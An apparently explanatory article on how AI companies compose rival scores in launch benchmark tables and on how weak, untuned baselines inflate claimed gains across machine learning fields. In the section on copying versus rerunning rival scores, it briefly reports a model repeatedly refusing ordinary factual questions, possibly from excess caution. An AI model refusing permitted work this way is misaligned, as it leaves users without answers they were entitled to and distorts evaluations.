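Gemini led under one of the four matched methods. Its 2.7-point lead was statistically significant, at about seven standard errors on more than 14,000 questions. But the fallback rule added 5 points to Gemini's score and almost nothing to GPT-4's. Google had found a procedure that suited its own model and then applied it to GPT-4. This is the same problem as the borrowed prompt, though the procedure takes more computation.

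Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, answered the following week. Its researchers had earlier developed Medprompt, a prompting strategy for medical questions. The Decoder's *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks* reports that they extended it with a simpler prompting method and a rule for combining the answers from both. GPT-4 then scored 90.10% on MMLU, against Gemini's 90.04%. That difference, about eight questions, is too small to show that GPT-4 is the better model, and Gemini might have gained from the same treatment. GPT-4's improvement matters more, because it scored 2.8 points higher than it had under Google's method, which is as large as Gemini's original lead.

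The comparison on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, was also uneven. Gemini's 94.4% came from a majority vote over 32 answers, while Google listed GPT-4's 92.0% as the result of extra training and five worked examples. In the text of the report, Google nevertheless called 92% the previous best "with the same prompting technique". On HumanEval, a programming test, Gemini led by 7.4 points over a score copied from OpenAI. On the four other text benchmarks where Google had run GPT-4 itself, Gemini led by between 0.3 and 1.0 points. Because the tests differ, the contrast proves nothing by itself, but it is consistent with The Decoder's conclusion that the two models were about equal.

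### How companies fill in the rival columns

Google now documents its sources in more detail. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash, dated May, uses each rival developer's own published score unless it states otherwise. It takes the score at the highest reasoning setting where one exists and the best available score where it doesn't. The exceptions are numerous enough that a single table contains several kinds of comparison:

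| Benchmark | Gemini's score | Rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Google's runs, with an internal version of its Antigravity scaffold | Each developer's published score |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | Google's runs, with the benchmark's default scaffold | Public leaderboard, same scaffold |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | Google's runs | Google's runs for GPT-5.5, published scores for others |
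| MRCR v2 (long documents) | Google's runs | Google's runs |
| Finance Agent v2 | Public leaderboard | Public leaderboard |

The scores in the Finance Agent row come from one outside tester. In the Terminal-Bench row, every model at least runs in the same scaffold, the software that surrounds the model. The SWE-Bench Pro row compares Gemini in Google's scaffold with each rival in the scaffold its developer chose, and customers may not be able to get the internal version that Google used. Google says it followed the benchmark's official method and averaged five runs, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct for the different scaffolds.

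Where no published score exists, a company has to run the rival model itself. Google did this for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, running rivals on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, among other tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, generally takes other companies' scores from their own publications or public leaderboards, but Anthropic, like Google, ran some of the tests itself.

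### Four launches in one week

Google, Meta and OpenAI released models within days of Fable 5.1. Marie (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI models, compared the four launch tables in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* and concluded that they were assembled partly from one another.

On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 67.4% for Fable 5.1, Google reported 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, and OpenAI reported 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores did not come from a single experiment, though ranking them would put Meta first and Anthropic a distant last. Google and Meta tested their own models and took their rivals' scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Tenten (2026) found that Meta's 75.4% was still missing from that leaderboard on September 4.

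Meta's score also came from a version that few people could use. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, Meta reached 75.4% with a "max reasoning" setting that it was holding back for more safety testing. The restricted setting may not be much better overall, since Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) puts it at 62 on the firm's index of many benchmarks and the publicly available one at 61.

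The top three DeepSWE scores are too close to rank in any case. They lie within 1.7 points of each other, and with 113 tasks, the standard error formula gives about 4 points for a score near 74%. Google said in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* that its model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on this benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%, which is 0.1 points ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5 and 1.1 ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, on a benchmark where one task is worth 0.9 points.

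Marie's evidence for copying is that the same sequences of numbers appear in several tables. Anthropic reported 65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6% for three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, and OpenAI's table has the same three figures. The companies' own documents support this, and one row is an especially clear example of combining scores from different sources. The scores below are for that row, Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work on a computer's command line.

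| Model | Anthropic's own runs | Public leaderboard, as Anthropic cites it | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6 | – | 52.6 |
| Opus 5 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Fable 5 | 24.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |

OpenAI seems to have used Anthropic's score for the newest Claude model and the leaderboard's scores for the two older ones. Mixing the sources makes Fable 5.1's improvement over Fable 5 look 3.3 points larger than in Anthropic's own runs. This didn't benefit OpenAI, and the differences are within the noise Anthropic reports, so it probably didn't mislead anyone here.

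OpenAI also appears to have changed one of these rows, Terminal-Bench 4.0, after its launch. Marie gives the scores as 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5, which are Anthropic's numbers. Vellum, a software company, quoted the same scores from OpenAI's announcement. The announcement now lists 44.5% and 52.6%. The 44.5% matches the leaderboard. The 52.6% matches neither Anthropic's figure nor the 51.8% that Anthropic cites from the leaderboard, so perhaps the leaderboard score had changed.

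### One model with three scores

Copying a rival's score is riskier when different tests share the same name. For OSWorld 2.0, Marie found Opus 5 listed at 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables and at 68.3% in Meta's. OpenAI reports 70.2%.

OSWorld 2.0 gives an agent 108 long tasks on a virtual computer, which it operates using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Each task has several weighted checkpoints, and the scores discussed here are partial scores, the average credit across checkpoints. Opus 5 gets 75.4% on this measure but 39.6% if only tasks with every checkpoint satisfied count, so a table that mixed the two measures would be off by about 36 points.

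Anthropic says it got its 75.4% using the version of the tasks that the benchmark's creators released in August 2026, with the creators' later corrections and its own fixes to the task setup and grading scripts. It reran Opus 5 under those conditions and warned that the results "are not directly comparable" with those from earlier releases. Marie reports that Google says it copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI declined to copy the figure. It used only the tasks that work without internet access, under the official settings, and took Claude scores that the benchmark's creators had reproduced on the same subset.

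The choice decides who wins. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 72.6%, and the last column shows Astra's lead over Opus 5 under each published figure.

| Who published Opus 5's score | Score | Astra's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, then Google | 75.4 | −2.8 |
| OpenAI | 70.2 | +2.4 |
| Meta | 68.3 | +4.3 |

Only the middle row compares the two models on the same tasks with the same grading. OpenAI was right to leave out the higher score, even though it benefited from the omission. This left an empty cell for Fable 5.1, the strongest Claude model, because Anthropic had published its score only on the modified tasks.

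The gap on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, is much larger and harder to explain. Anthropic and OpenAI both report 26.9% for Opus 5, but Marie found 50.3% in Meta's table. GPT-5.6 Sol has 19.6% in Anthropic's table, 18.1% in that of its developer, OpenAI, and 46.7% in Meta's. Marie suspects that the tables used different revisions of the benchmark, or different tools, budgets or scoring. Both rivals scored far higher in Meta's table than in the others, so the gap is not evidence that Meta treated them badly. But a model that matched Opus 5 in Meta's setup would seem to beat it by 23 points if its score there were compared with Anthropic's figure for Opus 5.

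### What the scaffold adds

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem. The model writes a request, such as a search for a function's name, and the scaffold, the software around the model, carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the agent submits a change to the code, which a set of tests then checks. Because the scaffold runs this loop, its designers decide such things as whether the model gets a second try after a crash.

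Scaffolds also determine what a model remembers. When a long session reaches the limit on how much text the model can take in, most scaffolds replace the earlier work with a summary. OpenAI notes that such a summary can leave out why an attempted fix failed, so the model may try it again. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative in Codex, its programming agent, that lets the model keep notes and search its earlier work. A rival tested in a scaffold without a similar feature would be at a disadvantage on long tasks, however capable the underlying model.

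Epoch AI found that switching only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from China, by up to 15%. The choice of scaffold tends to affect weaker models more. Marie cites an older result in which SWE-agent, one of the first such scaffolds, raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points. These effects are several times larger than the gaps between most of the leading models in the September tables.

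The way a scaffold presents documents can matter as much as the tools it provides. In OfficeQA Pro, agents answer questions from old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic gave its models text already extracted from the pages, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1%. Databricks, which made the benchmark, had Fable 5 read the pages as images, and it scored 57.9%. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic warns readers about this difference in how the documents were presented. A rival model that used extracted text and beat Databricks' figure by 9 points might be no more capable than Fable 5.

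A few sentences in the prompt can also change scores on an agent benchmark. FrontierCode fails a change if the agent edits files outside the scope of the task, even when the edit is helpful. Anthropic noticed that Fable 5.1 lost points this way and that an instruction to be brief reduced the unwanted edits. To keep to the official test, it reported the scores without that instruction. OpenAI ran Astra with an added instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files. On the larger version of the benchmark, Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%.

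OpenAI disclosed the message, said it resembled one that Codex users get anyway, and said it had not optimized it for the test. Under the rule that each model should run as its developer recommends, that is legitimate. It is still an instruction of the kind that Anthropic had found useful and left out, and a lead of 0.9 points over Fable 5.1 is too small to survive the difference. (The older Fable 5 scored 64.9%, so Astra did not come first in this row anyway.)

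Sometimes a company changes the setup for its own model, but the model's lead is so large that the change is unlikely to explain all of it. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, which altered two settings, and reported a score of 99.9%, compared with 30.2% for Opus 5. OpenAI says the alterations did not specifically target the benchmark, but it gives no score for Astra without them. Regardless of how much the harness raised Astra's score, the Opus 5 figure was out of date within weeks, because by November ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, listed newer models from Google and Anthropic above 97%.

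Better benchmarks can reduce the problem. Scores on earlier versions of Terminal-Bench were sensitive to time limits and to the memory available to the agent. According to Anthropic, version 4.0 allows more of both, and the choice of scaffold now matters less. Anthropic reported scores of 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the leaderboard, with the same scaffold, listed 51.8% and 44.5%.

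### Effort, attempts and missing tasks

Most leading models let the user choose how long they reason, and this setting changes benchmark scores by several points. Cursor, which makes programming software, tested Fable 5.1 on its own benchmark. The model scored 73.4% at maximum effort and 68.0% at medium, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% at maximum. Fable 5.1 therefore led by 6.2 points when both models ran at maximum effort, but by 0.8 points when it ran at medium and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at maximum.

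Launch tables don't always compare models at the same effort level. Anthropic's results for Chartography, a test of reading specialised charts, show Claude models at maximum effort beside Gemini 3.7 Flash at medium, because the benchmark's maker had published Gemini's score at that setting. The results also mix scores with and without tools. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with software for cropping and analysing images, while the Gemini and GPT scores are without tools. Anthropic labels these differences, but a reader who compares only the tallest bars will misjudge how the models compare.

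Google by default takes every rival at its maximum setting, which is usually generous to the rival. On FrontierCode, however, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, because at higher settings it made more of the small unrequested edits that the benchmark penalises. OpenAI avoids this problem by reporting the highest score at any effort, but doing so biases scores upward. If five settings were equally good and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five would be 2.3 points too high on average. The score of a model whose developer had fixed the effort in advance would not be inflated in this way.

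The number of attempts needs more care still. Averaging several runs doesn't raise a score, but counting a task as solved if any run succeeds, as pass@k does, can raise it a good deal. Anthropic ran two of its models three times on each task in Toolathlon, a test of using office and web applications, and the same runs give three different scores:

| Model | Average of single attempts | Solved at least once in three | Solved all three times |
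|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80.6 | 87.0 | 73.1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 73.1 |

Fable 5.1 never beats Opus 5 when both are scored on the same measure. A table that gave Fable 5.1 three attempts and Opus 5 one would show Fable 5.1 ahead, 81.5% to 80.6%, but Anthropic made no such comparison. If anything, its comparison favored Opus 5, the older model, because Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with safety filters on and copied Opus 5's scores from earlier tests with the filters off.

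Limits that apply to every model can still hurt the baseline more, as the output limits in mathematics tests did. OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 20 recent vulnerabilities in web-browser software. Its table lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol, a sevenfold improvement. In a footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's score an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, which it says customers using the model at full effort would not face. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits, which reduces the improvement to a little over threefold, still a large gain.

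Companies sometimes leave out tasks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. The true figure would be close to 70% if the missing problems were typical. But problems that are awkward to set up may also be harder to solve, and a rival that attempted all 500 would have been scored on them.

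### Do the published scores hold up?

The best direct check suggests that developers' own scores have some value, at least for one benchmark. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the score from its own standardised runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
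|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference between the developer's score and its own by the standard error of its own score. Every result was between -1 and 1, so none was statistically significant, which would have required a result above 1.96 or below -1.96. Developers could have raised their scores by voting over many answers, as Google did on MMLU in 2023, but Epoch AI found no sign that they had.

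The test could not have caught mild exaggeration. Epoch AI's standard errors run from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by about 4 to 6 points to fail. Mistral had not published a score for its model, and Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that the company had endorsed. Six of the other seven published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. If errors in both directions were equally likely, six or more of the seven would be higher about one time in sixteen. This is at most a hint that developers' scores run slightly high, and the cause could be innocent, since developers know which settings suit their own models.

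Epoch AI acknowledges that its check covers only one model per developer, all released between 2023 and 2025, on one multiple-choice benchmark that needs no scaffold. The check also covers only the scores developers reported for their own models, so it would not detect a company that reported its own score accurately but compared it with a score from a badly run test of a rival's model.

The result does help with copied scores. If outsiders can reproduce OpenAI's published GPQA Diamond score for GPT-5, then Google can copy it into a launch table without much risk of understating GPT-5. For simple benchmarks, a composite table is probably about as good as a fresh experiment. There is no comparable check across developers for agent benchmarks. Anthropic's close match with the Terminal-Bench leaderboard is encouraging, but it covers only Anthropic's models in Anthropic's own scaffold.

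### Copying a rival's score or running the rival again

Marie thinks copying a competitor's score can be better than running the competitor in an unfamiliar or poorly tuned setup, provided the company names the source and the test conditions really are the same. Marie objects to unequal treatment, where the new model gets a fresh evaluation, a long search for good settings and the newest scaffold, while its rivals get older scores or scores at lower effort.

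There is a good argument for copying a rival's published score. The rival's developer wants to find the settings that show its model at its best, so the score should fall only slightly short of what the model can do. A competitor has no such incentive and may run into behaviour it doesn't know how to handle. For its *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (March 2026), Google ran every model itself on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, and noticed that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku kept refusing to answer on the grounds that it had no reliable information. The model may have lacked the facts, or it may have known some of them and been made too cautious by the prompt. Google reported the behaviour, which is more than most testers do, but readers can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

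HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to medical questions, shows why it helps to rerun rival models rather than copy their published scores. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, following what it describes as the benchmark's intended procedure, with an OpenAI model as the grader and an adjustment for answer length. The Claude models scored 2.4 to 4.0 points lower than Anthropic had reported. Fable 5 has 60.9% in OpenAI's table, while Anthropic's published score of 63.3% would have put it almost level with Astra's 63.4%.

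The rerun helped OpenAI, which did it, and that may look suspicious, but the copied scores would have come from a different grading procedure than Astra's. On a test where a model marks the answers, the choice of marker can matter a great deal. Anthropic cites a paper on a different benchmark, DRACO, in which changing the grader moved scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. OpenAI's version is therefore the better comparison between the models, provided its grader doesn't favour OpenAI's style of answer, which readers can't rule out from the table.

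So Marie's condition about identical test conditions matters most. It is easy to meet on GPQA Diamond, where there is little to vary. On OSWorld 2.0 it failed within a week, because Anthropic had repaired the tasks and Google copied the result. For agent benchmarks, the most trustworthy rows are those in which one outside organisation ran every model. Anthropic's system card includes several, such as FrontierSWE, where the company Proximal ran each model at maximum effort, with five trials per task and the same scaffold. Fable 5.1 came first with 0.57 out of 1, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.32. A shared scaffold may still suit some models better than others, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI chose this one.

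## How common are weak baselines in machine learning, and why do they persist?

Researchers who re-examine published comparisons in machine learning usually find many weak baselines. On one popular search-engine test, a third of papers used a baseline that scored below the median entry in the original 2004 competition. In graph learning, two-thirds of papers reported a score for at least one method that was significantly lower than a score already published for that method. Among papers that claimed to beat standard methods for solving fluid equations, 79% used a weak baseline. Most of these counts come from fields where someone already suspected a problem, so they don't show how common weak baselines are in machine learning as a whole. Weak baselines also include rival methods that were poor choices to begin with, as well as untuned ones.

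### Search, recommendation and image matching

Information retrieval, the study of search engines, has the longest record on weak baselines because its researchers have long shared test collections of documents, queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. A system's score, its mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results.

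In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues (2009) surveyed 108 papers from two leading conferences, published between 1998 and 2008, that reported scores on these collections. Many claimed significant improvements, yet scores on the classic task of ranking documents for a query did not rise over the decade. On a collection from 1998, the free search engine Terrier scored 0.248, higher than all but four of the results published after its release in 2005. Scores on a different task, finding the key web pages on a topic, did improve steadily, so the survey could detect progress where it occurred.

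Several methods can each beat a weak baseline but bring no further gain when combined, if they all fix the same weakness. Suppose a plain search engine misses documents that use a synonym of the query. One team adds synonyms from a dictionary, and another adds words from the top-ranked results. Each team beats the plain engine, but each addition may do nothing for an engine that already has the other. A gain over a weak baseline is therefore poor evidence that a method would improve a good system.

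Ten years later, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, repeated the exercise with 109 papers that used a collection from a 2004 competition. In 36 of them (33%), the baseline scored below the competition's median entry, and in 25, even the best new result scored below it. In 65, the best result was below what a freely available search program achieves with its default settings. Only six papers beat the competition's best entry, and the highest score dated from 2009, though not all of the papers set out to raise the score.

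Yang and colleagues also applied five neural ranking models to a well-tuned conventional system that scored 0.303. Only one, DRMM, improved the score significantly, to 0.315. DRMM's developers had reported a gain from 0.255 to 0.279, so its gain over the stronger baseline was about half as large.

Recommendation research has a similar history. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 deep-learning methods for recommending items such as films, all from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce seven. They generally ran those seven with the settings reported as best in the original papers, and tuned each simple method that needed it with 35 rounds of automatic search. Six of the seven often did worse than a simple method, such as recommending items that similar users had chosen. The seventh beat the simple methods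 by 10 to 20%, but did not always beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011.

The most striking case came from a dataset called Epinions. The researchers hid one item from each user's history and checked whether a method put it among its top five suggestions. Recommending the same popular items to everyone succeeded for 54% of users, while a neural method succeeded for 42%. The neural method's developers had not compared it with the popularity rule. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

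The effect of equal tuning is easiest to see in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. A search with one photograph of a bird can then find others of the same species. Recent papers had often claimed to double the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 13 training objectives and one variant, published between 2006 and 2019, on three image collections. Each method received the same network, the same image processing and 50 rounds of automatic tuning on data kept separate from the test data, and its results were averaged over ten training runs with the best settings.

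The upward trend mostly disappeared. In one version of the test, the top match from contrastive loss, a method from 2006, was a bird of the right species 68.1% of the time, a higher rate than any newer method achieved. The best newer methods beat it by 3.7 points on photographs of cars and 3.1 points on photographs of products, which is some progress but far from a doubling.

### Claims to beat standard equation solvers

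Engineers simulate moving air and water with partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure vary over space and time. Standard solvers typically divide space into a grid and calculate an approximate answer. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce approximate answers faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article comparing the speed of machine learning with that of a standard solver on fluid-related equations. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. They judged that 60 of those 76 used a weak baseline and 14 a strong one, with two in doubt.

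McGreivy and Hakim counted a baseline as strong only if the article compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and if the standard solver was efficient for that equation. Articles often broke the accuracy rule by timing the network against the same precise solver that produced its training data. The network's answers were less accurate, and the solver could have matched that accuracy much faster on a coarser grid. McGreivy and Hakim point out that this kind of comparison could make a solver appear orders of magnitude faster than itself if one run used a coarser grid than the other.

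They reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In nine cases the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the old one, and in seven it beat the neural network. Four of the ten are below.

| Equation | Published result for machine learning | Result against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible flow in two dimensions | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Advection (transport by a current) in one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
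| Burgers' equation (a simple model of shock waves) | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation in two dimensions | up to 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple problems, so the seven defeats don't give a failure rate for the field. The 79% figure is more reliable. McGreivy and Hakim gave an article the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure, although the verdicts still depend on two specialists' view of what an efficient solver is. They also noticed that articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains, so the largest speed-ups are the most suspect.

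### A census of graph learning

The largest and most recent count so far comes from *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026). It covers graph learning, which deals with data made of connected items, such as the atoms in a molecule or papers that cite one another. Ritzert used language models to collect results from the tables of published papers. By 15 October 2026, the database held 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Many papers test the same methods on the same datasets, so Ritzert could check whether a paper reported a significantly worse score for a method than an earlier paper had.

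In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a score already published for the same method. This was true of 16.8% of individual results, or 24.8% if scores from later papers also count. The share of papers is higher because a paper needs only one such result to be counted. If one in six comparable results falls short in this way, and these are spread at random, a paper with six comparable results has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one.

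Ritzert also measured how much these differences mattered. Let p be the score a paper gives a method, c the best score in the database for that method, and r the record on the dataset by any method. The measure is

|p − c| / |p − r|,

the share of the distance to the record that disappears when the better score replaces the paper's. If a paper lists a rival at 80%, another paper got 86% with it, and the record is 90%, the share is 6/10. In 38.5% of cases the better score closed at least half the distance. The proportion ranged from 26.2% on datasets of citation networks to 75.0% on a group of datasets designed to test connections between distant items.

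The paper that introduced Peptides-struct, one of the datasets in that last group, reported a low score for GCN, a simple and widely used graph network. After better tuning, GCN held the record on that dataset. Ritzert and three colleagues had already found in 2023 that low baseline scores on these datasets had exaggerated the advantage of graph transformers, a newer kind of model.

Papers also overlooked plain neural networks that ignore the connections. In 57.3% of the papers that used Cornell, an older dataset, every reported graph method scored below the best published result for such a network. This comparison is a little unfair to the older papers, since Ritzert used the best score for the plain network regardless of when it appeared.

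The census has several weaknesses, some of which could make the problem look smaller and others larger. When Ritzert checked ten papers by hand, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the software had found only 63.9% of those it should have. Missing results can hide an earlier, better score, which would make the problem look smaller. Mixing incompatible results would usually make it look larger. For example, the database treats "GCN" and "GCN (tuned)" as one method, and papers may have added components to a method without renaming it, or tested it under different rules.

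The significance tests also favor the claim that baselines are weak. Ritzert tested each difference at the 5% level without correcting for the number of comparisons, and counted any difference as significant where neither paper gave a standard deviation. The best of many published scores is also partly due to luck. If 20 papers tested a method equally well, the highest score would on average be almost two standard deviations above the mean by chance alone, so an ordinary score can look outdated next to it.

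A census of this kind can't detect a baseline that every paper ran badly. If every metric-learning paper had given contrastive loss the same low score, a database like Ritzert's would have shown no discrepancy. It also can't show how many papers would have reached a different conclusion with better baselines. The 67.1% figure is therefore a fair measure of how often graph-learning papers contain an outdated score, but not of how many make false claims.

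*NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) assessed 121 papers from NeurIPS 2017, a leading general conference, that proposed methods for learning from labelled examples. Only 55% reported a comparison with a state-of-the-art method, though some of the others gave a reasonable alternative. Only 3% tested the difference formally. The reviewers recorded whether a strong competitor was present, not whether anyone had tuned it, so at most 55% of the papers had a strong and well-tuned competitor. The sample is now nine years old, but because it came from a general conference rather than a field already under suspicion, it suggests that the problem was not confined to a few specialities.

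### How honest tuning creates a false gap

Tuning only one of two equally good methods makes it look better, as the earlier example of 50 tries against one showed. Even 20 tries can create a sizeable gap. Suppose each method's score varies across configurations in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developers of one method try 20 configurations and report the best, but run the other method once, with an average configuration. The highest of 20 draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the favoured method will appear to lead by about 3.7 points. The lead grows with the number of tries, as follows.

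| Configurations tried for the new method | Average false lead over one random try, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

Most of the benefit of tuning comes from the first few tries, so a little tuning of the baseline makes a comparison much fairer, even if the tuning budgets remain unequal. If the developers had tried just eight configurations for the baseline, the false lead would have shrunk from 3.7 points to 0.9.

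Readers can rarely do this calculation for a real paper because they don't know how many configurations the developers tried. Developers who adjust settings by hand over several months may not know how many configurations they tried either. Gundersen and colleagues cite a survey by Bouthillier and Varoquaux that put the rate of manual tuning at about 45% at two leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Researchers also choose which rivals and benchmarks to report, as Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) warn in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, and each choice is another chance to select a favourable result.

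The remedy depends on why the configurations scored differently. If some really are better, the new method's score is accurate but the baseline's is too low, and equal tuning would correct it. If they differ only by luck, the winning score is too high and will probably fall on new test questions.

*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives an exact formula for the second case, in which every candidate is equally good. It follows the candidates' running totals one question at a time. If candidate k has a total of uₖ and will score Yₖ on the next question, measured from its average, the question adds to the leading total an expected

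E[max(uₖ + Yₖ)] − max uₖ.

Suppose two candidates are tied, and each is equally likely to gain or lose a point on the next question, independently of the other. At least one gains a point three times in four, so the leading score rises by half a point on average, although neither candidate is expected to improve. If one is already two points ahead, the other can at best draw level, and the next question adds nothing to the leading score on average. Picking the higher scorer therefore inflates the winning score most when the candidates are close together, as they often are near the end of tuning.

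In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Card and colleagues proposed expected-performance curves, which plot a method's expected best score against the number of configurations tried, so that readers can see unequal tuning effort. In the example above, the two methods have identical curves, and the false lead comes from comparing one method's score after 20 tries with the other's after one. If a paper prints both curves, readers can compare the methods at any tuning budget.

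Drawing the curve does not require a new search for every budget. A researcher who has tried B configurations sorts the scores from lowest to highest and imagines drawing n of them at random, with repeats allowed. The chance that the i-th score is the highest one drawn is

(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ.

With three scores of 70, 72 and 80 and a budget of two tries, the best score has a 1/9 chance of being 70, a 3/9 chance of being 72 and a 5/9 chance of being 80, so the expected best score is 76.2.

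Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and found that it tends to be too low. This happens because the imagined draws can pick the same configuration twice, which wastes a try. Averaging over the three possible pairs of different configurations gives 77.3 instead, and Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased estimator. The bias is larger when there are fewer trials to draw from, so a researcher who runs 50 trials of a new method and five of the baseline could understate the baseline's performance even on a curve meant to make the comparison fair.

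### Why researchers tune their own method more

Developers have spent months learning which settings matter for their own method, and may be running a rival method for the first time. McGreivy and Hakim say that in fluid simulation, even researchers with years of experience find it hard to predict which standard solver will do best on a particular equation. Many of the people who train neural networks for fluid simulation come from machine learning and lack that experience.

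Tuning baselines also takes a lot of computing time, while copying a score from an earlier paper takes a minute. If a paper compares a new method with ten baselines on five datasets, and a fair search takes 20 configurations per method on each dataset, the new method needs 100 training runs and the baselines need 1,000. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues note that tuning a neural recommendation method can take days or weeks even on a small dataset.

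Publications seldom reveal how much effort the baselines received. Mukhtar, Jannach and Wotawa (2024), in *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction*, reviewed 56 papers on using neural networks to find faults in computer programs, all from leading software-engineering conferences between 2019 and 2022. They recorded what each paper or its published code disclosed about tuning:

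| What the papers disclosed | New method | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed tuning at all | 73% | 22% |
| Gave the range of settings searched | 25% | 6% |
| Gave the best settings found | 7% | none |

Some authors may have tuned their baselines without mentioning it. Mukhtar and colleagues find this a little surprising, since tuning could take weeks and authors would normally want credit for it. They suggest that some authors put much more effort into their own method than into the baselines. But they did not rerun any experiments, so the table is evidence of poor documentation and only indirect evidence of poor tuning.

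The rewards for publishing encourage the same imbalance. In *Winner's Curse?* (2018), Sculley and colleagues noted that researchers are under pressure to beat the best published result, and doing so is often nearly a condition of acceptance. Spending another month improving the baseline can only make a paper harder to publish. Armstrong and colleagues partly blamed reviewers for accepting papers with demonstrably weak results. They proposed that even a significant improvement over a poor baseline should not be enough for publication, and acknowledged that many papers of the time would have failed that test.

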